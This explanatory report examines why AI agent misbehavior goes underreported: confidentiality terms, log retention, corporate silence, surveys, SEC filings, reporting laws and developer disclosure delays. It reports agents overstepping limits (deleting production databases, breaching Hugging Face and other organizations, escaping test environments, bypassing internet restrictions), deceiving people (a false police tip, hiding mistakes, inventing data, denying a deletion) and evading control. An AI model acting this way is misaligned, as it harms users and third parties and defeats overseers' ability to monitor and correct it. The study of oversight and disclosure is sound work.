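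In a hypothetical example, coding makes up one sixth of conversations and half of reported incidents, so coding conversations produce reports at five times the rate of other conversations. Coding agents could misbehave five times as often, programmers could be five times as likely to report misbehavior, or both rates could be higher, such as 2.5 times the misbehavior and twice the reporting. Usage figures don't show which explanation is correct.

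The same problem affects the gap between men and women. Anthropic found that women used Claude Code for a smaller share of their sessions than men did, by 6.3 percentage points after adjusting for occupation. Women also handed over complete tasks less often and worked with Claude more iteratively. If women are underrepresented among people who report misbehaving agents, part of the reason would be that they use agents less.

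### What a technical, well-connected user can do

Even if misbehavior were equally common everywhere, technically active users with good contacts would be more likely to get cases into the public record, partly because they are better able to recognize that something is wrong. Few people feel very confident using chatbots. About three in ten adults under 30 told Pew that they were extremely or very confident in using them, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. The figure was 22% for men and 15% for women. Confidence isn't the same as skill, and an overconfident user may miss more than a cautious one. Still, someone who doesn't know how a chatbot normally behaves will find it hard to tell a strange reply from an ordinary one.

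Whether people notice and report an AI error depends at least as much on the kind of task as on the person. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but the one in five adults who ask chatbots for medical advice have no such test. They may not learn that an answer about a drug was wrong until someone falls ill, if they learn it at all.

A second advantage is having evidence, because coding agents and chatbots leave a written exchange that the user can copy. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that screenshots can also capture what an agent did outside any chatbot conversation, and that people who post them often explain what they think went wrong. Other AI products leave much less evidence. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than the 49% who use chatbots, and 35% had a smart speaker. Readers can't share a link to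 a search summary as they can to a chatbot conversation, and a smart speaker's answer is gone once spoken unless the owner knows where to find a log. Misbehavior in these products could reach more people than misbehavior by a coding agent and still produce fewer usable reports.

The third advantage is an audience, which matters most for databases that depend on the news. The same post is much more likely to reach a journalist if it comes from someone with a large following or friends in the press than from someone with 40 followers. An audience matters less for the X study, whose software could pick up a post that hardly anyone had read. People without a large audience can enter a collection if researchers look for them.

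The Replit case had all three advantages. The user, an investor, described the deletion on X. Recognizing the problem took no deep technical knowledge, because the instructions were explicit and the data was gone. A session with a coding agent also leaves a written record of the user's instructions and the agent's replies, which makes the story easier to check than a complaint about a spoken answer. Software companies and technology reporters also tend to pay attention to technology investors. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the incident attracted significant attention and forced Replit to update its agent.

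If the same deletion happened at a small firm, to a bookkeeper who had been told to try the tool, she might assume that she had pressed the wrong button. If she suspected the agent, she would probably tell her manager or write to Replit's support team. The company could learn as much from her complaint as from the investor's, but the public wouldn't hear about it. The Replit case alone can't show how often failures stay private, but it does show that publicity can affect which failures a company fixes, as well as which ones outsiders hear about.

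### Complaints that stay with the company

Many chatbots have a thumbs-down button, which lets users complain without an X account, a screenshot or followers. The developer receives the complaint and decides whether to publish anything about it, so it learns more from the button than the public does.

The share of users who ever press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or who file a complaint with the company, would help show how much dissatisfaction goes unreported. Anthropic's June report, which covers what people ask Claude to do, what Claude produces and how respondents feel about AI at work, includes neither figure. These rates would also need careful interpretation, since people press thumbs-down because an answer was wrong, too long or unwelcome, and may give a thumbs-up to a conversation that is harming them.

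Anthropic could answer the question more directly with its linked survey, which already connects people's responses with a sample of their sessions without exposing individual conversations. It could ask respondents whether Claude had ever acted against their instructions and, if so, whether they told anyone and whom they told. The answers would still miss misbehavior that nobody noticed, and they would come from a group that is 12% women unless Anthropic corrected for this. But they would distinguish people who saw nothing from people who saw something and told no one, which a count of public posts cannot do.

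## Why do failures in business deployments rarely become public?

Someone who uses a chatbot at home can post a screenshot without asking anyone, but at work other people have a say. Suppose an insurance company builds an assistant for its claims handlers on a developer's model, and the assistant starts saying it has checked documents it never opened. A claims handler may notice and tell her manager, who may tell the IT department. The legal department may get involved if a policyholder loses money. The developer may never find out. Any of these people could tell the public, but contracts, job rules and the insurer's interests give most of them a reason not to.

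### Confidentiality clauses

AI developers promise business customers that they will keep their exchanges with the model confidential. Under OpenAI's business terms, "Confidential Information includes Customer Content", and whoever receives confidential information may use it only for the purposes of the agreement. An archived version of Anthropic's business terms has a nearly identical rule: "Customer Content is Customer's Confidential Information." Customer content is roughly what a customer's staff and software send to the model and what it sends back.

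These rules restrict the developer much more than the customer. If OpenAI found a log in which its model deceived the insurer's claims handlers, it couldn't simply publish the log. The insurer could, since OpenAI (2026) promises business customers that they own their inputs and outputs. But OpenAI's definition of confidential information applies to both sides, and it also covers technical and business information that the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential. If an OpenAI engineer privately explained to the insurer why the model had behaved this way, the insurer could still describe the incident but would probably have to keep the explanation to itself.

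### Logs that developers don't keep

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers can apply to have their content left out. Under the best-known option, zero data retention, OpenAI "does not retain their prompts or model responses after a request is processed", according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its staff can't review the content either. A few exceptions apply, such as images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI may also withdraw the option from a specific customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

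Automated checks still run on these customers' traffic, but until recently they judged each interaction separately, which is a poor way to catch a misbehaving agent. As an example of a risk that develops over the course of a task, OpenAI describes a system that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. A check of only the agent's latest step might show an ordinary command to delete a file.

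In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. When it flags something, OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity but doesn't see the content. The customer receives the full alert, investigates it using its own records, and decides whether to share any of those records with OpenAI.

Anthropic first moved in the opposite direction. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that business customers had to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Consumers were unaffected because Anthropic already keeps their inputs and outputs. Businesses objected that the rule made the models difficult to use with sensitive information, and by early September Anthropic was backing away from it, according to *Anthropic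 Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a replacement system, which it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The monitoring data will stay in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. The customer's own employees will review anything the software flags, as TechRadar reports in *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

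The objections to retention are reasonable, since customers of both companies handle health data, financial records and trade secrets. But under the new arrangements, only the customer has a full record of what the model did. Retention would have let the developer investigate failures, though it wouldn't have made them public. Developers keep these logs mainly to catch people who misuse a model, for example for cyberattacks. The logs may also show a model lying to an honest customer, but someone has to look for that.

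### Why the customer keeps quiet

A company that publicizes an AI failure may be blaming itself. The section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) states: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users must also set appropriate limits and review what the agents do. If the insurer announced that its agent had sent policyholders' files to the wrong people, it would be admitting that it had given the agent too much access or supervised it too little, and the policyholders' lawyers could use that admission. Companies rarely explain their silence, so it is unknown how often this worry is the deciding reason.

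Employees usually can't publish the evidence themselves. Logs from work are likely to contain source code, client data or other material that their employer forbids them to share. The employer may also control the logs. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, may be able to access, share and remove content, and their company decides how long to keep it. An employee could still complain without attaching a log, but the search of X by Shaffer Shane and colleagues skipped posts without an image or a chat link. If an engineer wrote "our agent wiped a test server today and then denied it" and left out the screenshot to protect her employer, her post would not be among the 698 incidents.

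Many failures are also never recorded as AI failures inside the company. When an agent breaks something, the IT department opens a ticket, restores the backup, narrows the agent's permissions and closes the ticket. The ticket may describe an access problem or a faulty update, which is often accurate but incomplete. The department can get the service running again without deciding whether the agent ignored an instruction.

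Sometimes the people who repair a failure don't know that the company had an AI agent running, so they can't attribute the failure to it. In *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey by the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of organizations had discovered in the past year AI agents they hadn't known about, although 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents.

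### What companies admit in surveys

Companies disclose more about AI failures when they aren't named. A survey commissioned by Token Security, which sells software for managing the accounts and permissions of AI agents and other programs, found that 65% of organizations had at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. According to The Paypers, a news site on the payments industry, 418 IT and security professionals answered online in January 2026. Among organizations with incidents, 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses.

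Two other surveys from the same winter produced very different numbers. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), roughly 8% of organizations reported AI-related incidents, about the same as a year earlier. In Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a press release from the business-services arm of The Economist Group, 98% reported a "disruptive" agent-related incident.

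| | Cloud Security Alliance | McKinsey | Economist Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | January 2026 | December 2025 to January 2026 | December 2025 to January 2026 |
| Respondents | 418 IT and security professionals | About 500 organizations, answered by people with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment | 804 executives at organizations with annual revenue of at least $500 million, in nine countries |
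| Backer | Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents | McKinsey, which advises companies on AI | Rubrik, which sells tools for monitoring agents and undoing their actions |
| Result | 65% had an agent-related incident in the past year | About 8% reported AI-related incidents | 98% had a disruptive agent-related incident |

The published summaries of all three surveys omit the question wording and any definition of an incident. This is a serious weakness because "agent-related incident" could include an agent deleting data against instructions, a criminal stealing an agent's password, or an employee connecting an agent to the wrong folder. Only the first is misbehavior by the AI system, but any of them can lead to data exposure.

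The Cloud Security Alliance's results are also odd in that no respondent reported an incident without material impact on the business. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, about nine in ten failures led only to wasted effort or lost trust. Either the respondents remembered only the harmful incidents, or the answer options made harmless ones hard to report.

The sponsors of the two higher figures sell products that companies buy when they worry about agents. A sponsor can get a large number without falsifying anything by choosing a broad question, respondents who deal with security problems all day, and the headline. Sampling error matters less than these choices. If the 418 professionals were a random sample, the margin of error on the 65% would be about five percentage points, but people who agree to answer a survey about agent security are unlikely to be a random sample.

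Some of the gap between 8% and 65% should come from how many organizations use agents at all. Every respondent in the Economist Enterprise survey had agents running, while McKinsey's trust survey included organizations at all stages. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey in May and June. Of those at companies with less than $1 billion in revenue, 22% said their company was scaling AI agents, compared with 40% at larger companies. If only 22% of the organizations in the trust survey were scaling agents, and every incident happened at one of them, the incident rate among them would be roughly 8/22, or 36%, which is still far below 65%. Definitions and the choice of respondents probably account for much of the rest. For example, a security engineer hears about faults that a manager in charge of AI investment doesn't.

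All three percentages count organizations, so they are also a poor measure of how often agents go wrong. If a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a year and one task in 10,000 ends in an incident, the company has about a 63% chance of at least one incident that year. A figure like 65% could therefore reflect heavy use of fairly reliable agents or light use of unreliable ones.

Even so, surveys, unlike named cases, report failures as a share of a known number of organizations, although outsiders can't check the details. The lowest figure, about 8% of 500 organizations, is 40 organizations, nearly as many as the 44 incidents METR had documented worldwide. The Cloud Security Alliance's 65% is about 270 organizations, while the registry by Kumar and colleagues has 336 records of agents from all sources, many of them demonstrations by security researchers. The definitions differ too much to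 calculate what share of failures goes unreported, and the published survey results don't include how many organizations told anyone outside. But the surveys would have to define an incident extremely loosely for most of these failures not to count.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies with securities registered in the United States have to describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a company can be liable for misleading statements. These filings are one of the few places where a business might have to write about its own AI failures.

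*Whose Risks Count?* tests whether it does, using 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages on AI into the same 24 types of risk, and their labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the data include a filing from before the incident and another from after it.

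In 950 of these 1,901 cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the incident. It disclosed the type both times in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in seven. A filing counted as disclosing the risk if it mentioned that kind of harm, even if it didn't mention the incident. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The case counted as covered because filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already included a risk of that type. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%.

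Incidents also rarely changed what companies wrote. In 45% of the 845 covered cases, companies left the relevant passage unchanged, and in another 44% they made edits that added nothing about that type of risk.

Companies that only use an AI system disclose less than those that build one. Company filings already included the relevant type of risk for 58% of incidents in which the company had provided the system, but for only 24% of those in which it had merely deployed it. The team suggests that this is because deployers rely on general warnings about defective products. Similarly, IT tickets record AI failures as ordinary software problems.

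Companies now warn about AI risks in their filings much more often. The share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But outsiders can't tell from a general warning about possible errors by AI agents whether a company has had no such errors or fifty.

The study takes all of its incidents from public databases, so every one had already become known by some other route. The 1.7% is the share of known incidents that companies reported themselves, and the study can't estimate how many others they kept private. It also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, and three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that does. If a warning about any AI harm counted as disclosure, the share of undisclosed cases would drop from 50% to 26%. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in only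 8 of its 150 incidents. Leaving an incident out of a filing usually breaks no rule, because one failure at a company of Alphabet's size may not matter to investors.

### How business failures come out

A business failure can become public when it hurts someone outside the company who is free to talk, as when Replit's agent deleted an investor's database. It can also become public when it forces the company to act visibly, as when the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Other failures come out through court cases, regulators or leaks.

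In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI tool had played a part in a 13-hour outage of one service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in December 2025. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes to the service, and the tool had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in.

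Amazon publicly disputed the report and blamed user error. It said an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have had, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the outage affected only the service customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region, and that no customers had contacted it about the outage. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

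The two accounts are largely compatible, since an agent can choose a drastic solution and overly broad permissions can let it carry that solution out. They differ on which of these to call the cause, and whether the outage counts as an AI incident depends on the answer. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but it is less clear whether a competent engineer would have chosen to. The engineers' instructions to Kiro and Kiro's log would help settle this, but Amazon hasn't published them.

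Without the leak, outsiders would probably not have learned of Kiro's role. Customers could see that a service was down, but not whether a person or an agent had caused it. The news came out about two months after the outage. The case also got attention because Amazon is famous and was selling Kiro. Since Amazon both built and used the tool, the episode also counts as a failure that a developer found in its own internal use.

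### What the law requires

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could replace leaks, but existing laws cover few business deployments, and the reports go to governments. Mengesha and colleagues summarize the main reporting duties.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report, and to whom | When it applies | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | The Act requires no publication |
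| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Since August 2025 | The Act requires no publication |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control, to the state | Since January 2026 | Anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same broad categories, to the state | From 2027 | The law requires no publication of reports |

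High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The rules for these systems have been postponed to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73, which will require companies to report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident, will probably have little practical effect before then.

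The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues object that this excludes many harms most people would call serious. The reports will also go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine them.

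California's threshold is much higher. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, although the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries.

None of these laws would likely have required a report on the Kiro outage, at least as Amazon described it. A coding tool isn't normally a high-risk system under the EU's rules, and an interruption to a cost-tracking service is far below California's threshold. The laws probably wouldn't require a report on the insurer's assistant either. The EU treats AI that sets prices or assesses risks for life and health insurance as high-risk, but that category may not include a tool that summarizes documents for claims handlers.

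Another problem with Article 55 is that it puts the duty to report on the model's developer, which may not know that anything happened. A developer that offers zero data retention can't read the customer's logs, and even its newer monitoring systems provide only a category and a severity. The developer depends largely on the customer to learn whether its model caused serious harm at a hospital or a bank, and the customer has the reasons for silence described above.

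General laws cover some of the remaining failures. If an agent exposes personal data, EU privacy law may require the company to notify a regulator and sometimes the people affected. The notice must describe the breach but need not classify it as an AI failure. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reporting, which left the vast majority of the world's AI deployments outside any reporting scheme.

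Evidence from another industry suggests that publishing failures can reduce them. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research on US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Mine operators already had to report injuries to a regulator, so much of the information existed before investors saw it. A law that only requires companies to report to an authority may not have that effect, though it would give the authority a record from which it could later publish figures.

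## What have developers' own records shown that outsiders had not reported?

AI developers hold logs, unseen by customers and journalists, of what their models did in testing, in training and in their own staff's daily work. Comparing the public record with these logs would be the best available way to check it. Outsiders see only what developers choose to publish, but even that includes failures nobody else had reported. In November 2026, a lawsuit also provided a first rough figure for how much one developer had held back.

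### METR's list of 44

METR collected the cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* for the study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it, in confidence, how they used and monitored AI. The 44 cases came from four sources.

| Where METR got the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| System cards, in which Anthropic describes a new model's abilities and risks | 21 |
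| METR's own evaluations of the models the companies shared | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Participating companies that shared a case anonymously | 2 |

No case came from an ordinary customer, partly because of how METR searched. It had an AI agent look through public documents and kept only individual incidents described in enough detail to grade. A system card can meet that standard more easily than a customer's screenshot. METR was also studying agents inside AI companies, so customers were not its main interest. Customers were still running into problems, since Shaffer Shane and colleagues found their 698 incidents on X over roughly the same months.

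METR believes most of the 24 cases from public documents happened during real use rather than in tests. For cases in system cards, that probably means use by the developer's own staff, since a card normally comes out with the model.

The total of 44 includes only 18 of the more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating in its own evaluations. METR picked the 18 it considered most interesting after a quick review. Anthropic had written up more individual cases than OpenAI, so its 21 cases to OpenAI's three don't show that Claude misbehaves more.

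None of the agents on the list took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it. These findings are less reassuring because the list includes only cases that somebody discovered. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that the companies missed or did not disclose.

The terms of METR's study let companies withhold some information. A company could withdraw any time before approving the release of its private information, and METR would not have announced the withdrawal. Companies could also redact or anonymize what they shared, and METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the redacted information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working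 relationships. The companies could not veto the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

METR says it updates the catalogue as it finds new cases. The catalogue still had 44 cases in mid-June 2026, and it is unclear whether it has grown since. The year's most serious known incidents began to come out a month later. METR tentatively plans a second study for late 2026.

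### How long cases stayed private

The table covers agent incidents from 2026 for which at least the publication date is known, plus one set of cases that began in late 2025. "Found" means the developer knew about the incident.

| What happened | When | Found | Made public | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models put files on public websites without asking | October 2025 and January 2026 | Unclear | September 16 | OpenAI |
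| Claude models entered the systems of three organizations during misconfigured evaluations | From April | Unclear, in a review of transcripts | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Agents used a German wiki as a message board | From mid-May | Probably by June 21 | September 4 | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face | July 9–13 | Days later, when Hugging Face told OpenAI | July 16 | Hugging Face |
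| Claude sent police a false tip about a murder | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | Unclear | Unclear | September 23 | News reports and OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | September 20 | Within minutes | Late September | OpenAI |

Most of the delay in the police case passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On one of these pages, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude claimed that it might have seen someone matching a description. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later and told the police nine days after that, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.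 Anthropic reported the incident publicly on October 9. The police then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam, according to Anderson's Associated Press story, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They had held it since July without knowing that an AI wrote it.

Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms. One could therefore blame the instructions more than the model, although that omission makes it hard to excuse inventing a witness. In a second case in Anthropic's report, Claude submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submission. The company said the incidents had minimal real-world impact.

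With the wiki, the longer delay came after OpenAI had probably found out. The site, DSEwiki, was an old forum for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI addresses appeared there on June 21, and Fortune (2026) reported that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after such visits. OpenAI didn't mention the episode publicly for another 75 days. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective then published their findings, including more than 15,000 edits by agents. Moderators had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history.

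Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared." Leaving out similar cases is reasonable for a company that wants to teach others about types of failure, and METR chose its 18 cases in much the same way. But it makes the published cases useless for judging frequency, because repeats of a familiar failure are left out. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the episode immediately.

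In Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, volunteers describe looking for more cases by searching for the odd names and repeated phrases that the agents had used on the wiki. They traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation, and for most sites nobody knows which company ran the agents. This method works only when agents leave text on public pages, so volunteers could not have used it to find the cases OpenAI published on September 16, in which its models hid mistakes or invented missing data during training.

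Hugging Face is the main case in which the victim noticed first. As a technology company with its own security team, it was well placed to spot an intruder. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days after the last activity its investigators reconstructed. Anthropic identified the three organizations in its evaluations by reviewing its own transcripts. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) traces those evaluations back to April. Six weeks after that disclosure, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case.

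Less is known about the Medicare portal breach. BBC News covered it on September 23, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), which four advocacy groups filed against several AI companies. The agent was working on a research task at the time, according to the AI Incident Database.

The quickest disclosure by a developer came when OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny. On September 20 its systems detected an agent's contact with an outside chatbot within minutes. But the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's summary of California's later lawsuit. The Press Trust of India reported the episode within about a week, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

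The table includes only cases that became public, so its typical delay is probably shorter than the true one. If ten incidents happened every month, and half became public after one month and half after twelve, then six months in, a reader would know of about 25 of the 60 incidents, all with a delay of one month.

Since September 16, OpenAI has had deadlines for disclosing safety incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams decide how to handle it. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organizations, will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay details.

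These deadlines would have helped with the wiki. If the false police tip had happened at OpenAI, they would not have helped with the 72 days during which nobody noticed it. The first six reports have a similar gap. The earliest incident dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behavior the company observed in the previous six months. If both statements are exact, the October incident went unnoticed for more than four months.

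### Twenty-seven cases out of more than 80

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company had recently admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. By then OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. If the two figures count the same kind of incident, OpenAI had publicly reported at most a third of the cases it knew of.

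NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's total also exceeds what outside researchers had found. A company spokesperson told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI would keep sharing information with the state.

This is one of the few numbers available for the disclosure stage of reporting, but no court has tested the allegations. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about, so outsiders can't match the 27 to the 80. A loss of control isn't necessarily a successful attack, and some recent cases may have been waiting for an investigation to finish. However, the 27 include cases that OpenAI published after the wiki report embarrassed it, so the share was presumably lower before September. The 80 also leave out any incidents OpenAI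 hadn't found, and it had learned of its most severe incident from the victim.

A much larger number had circulated in September. According to unnamed sources cited in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. In each, a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, whether or not the steps succeeded. Some incidents came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and most had caused no known real-world harm.

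The gap between 80 and tens of thousands could exist without anyone lying. The sources told Mills that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 2% of 500,000 runs contained something problematic, that would make 10,000 incidents, few of which would deserve their own public report. A rate for a defined set of tests is more useful than a total. Anthropic gave one in the system card for Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment whose tasks it couldn't solve otherwise.

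Government testers have also published a rate. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters, so 10 in 122 is not an estimate for ordinary use. But AISI did count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The findings were public by early August, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026).

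### Little about customers

Nearly everything in these records comes from testing, training or staff use. When agents damaged customers' property in 2026, the customers usually had to publicize it themselves. In July, software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model had deleted his production database after he asked it to generate test data. The same model deleted most of the files in the home directory of an AI startup founder's Mac. According to the AI Incident Database, which lists both cases, OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorized deletions and said it was adding safeguards. Both customers worked in software, so these cases provide little information about less technical users.

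*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to read customers' conversations, detect from users' responses that a model has done something wrong, and diagnose the failure. OpenAI does this only where users' settings allow it. The approach can catch complaints that users make only in the chat, so it is broader than any search of social media. Like Tang and colleagues' method, it tends to miss failures that the user doesn't notice.

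A company can monitor its own internal use of AI without waiting for someone to object. OpenAI has said that its automated review of internal coding agents found every case that employees had raised. It could make that comparison because it had both the logs and the staff reports. When the user is a business customer, confidentiality terms often prevent the developer from reading the logs, and the customer may have nobody assigned to read them. If a marketing firm's agent had sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the message would have gone to the same spam folder. The only other trace would have been in the firm's own logs, where Anthropic's review would probably never have found it.

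## How much misbehavior in other languages and countries goes unrecorded?

Cases of AI misbehavior in Hausa or Korean face the same obstacles to being recorded as cases in English, plus a language barrier, because the people who run and study the incident databases work mostly in English. Someone, usually a journalist at an English-language outlet, has to report the case in English. Nobody knows how many cases are missed because this doesn't happen. The databases show which countries their incidents come from, and some countries barely appear.

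### Africa's share of the databases

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026), a post on the AIID's blog, reports that incidents from African countries averaged about 1.3% of the total in AIM and 4.2% in the AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. More than 1.5 billion people live in Africa, roughly 18% of the world's population. Africa's share of recorded incidents is therefore less than a quarter of its share of the world's population in the AIID, and about a fourteenth in AIM.

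Population is a poor basis for comparison, though, because the number of cases depends on how much people use AI. Africa's share of AI use would be fairer. Iradukunda writes that governments, companies and individuals in Africa are adopting AI, but she gives no figure for how much they use it, and the conclusion depends heavily on that figure. The shares of use in this table are invented.

| If Africa's share of world AI use were | AIM's African share would be this much of the expected level | The AIID's would be |
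|---|---|---|
| 3% | 43% | 140% |
| 5% | 26% | 84% |
| 10% | 13% | 42% |

AIM underrepresents Africa in every row. The AIID may not underrepresent it much, or at all, if Africans still account for only a few percent of AI use.

Even an accurate figure for AI use would be relevant to only some of the entries. Most of the African incidents are deepfakes, scams and fraud, and a person can lose money to a cloned voice without ever using a chatbot. Most of these cases also aren't misbehavior by the software. If Iradukunda's percentages hold for the totals that Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026, the AIID has about 60 African incidents and AIM about 120. The relevant number, incidents in which an AI system acted against its own user, must be considerably smaller.

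Iradukunda attributes the gap to weak monitoring rather than to a failure of the databases, which rely on public reports. She describes the monitoring of AI harms in Africa as severely underdeveloped, so harms that are diffuse or happen inside institutions rarely become public. That is plausible, though she published this view on the AIID's own site and thanks two people connected with the database for their comments. Collection methods also seem to matter. The AIID's staff scan African news sources and fact-checking services, and Africa's share of its entries is three times its share of AIM's. Fact-checkers look for false content, which may be another reason deepfakes dominate the African entries. They rarely come across a chatbot that lied to one person in private.

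Africa is the best-documented gap, but other studies also find that incident records are geographically concentrated. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), three countries account for 60% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another public database. In the AIID, the top sources are American or European newspapers, and most incidents involve systems built by American companies. But a developer's nationality is weaker evidence of where an incident happened than it may seem, because people use American chatbots almost everywhere. If ChatGPT gave a nurse in Nairobi a dangerous answer, the AIID would record an American developer.

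The same pattern appears among the companies that outsiders watch. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any other company that doesn't file with the SEC, followed by TikTok, Anthropic and X. No Chinese chatbot developer is among the four. The paper notes that companies with less coverage may differ from those it could study.

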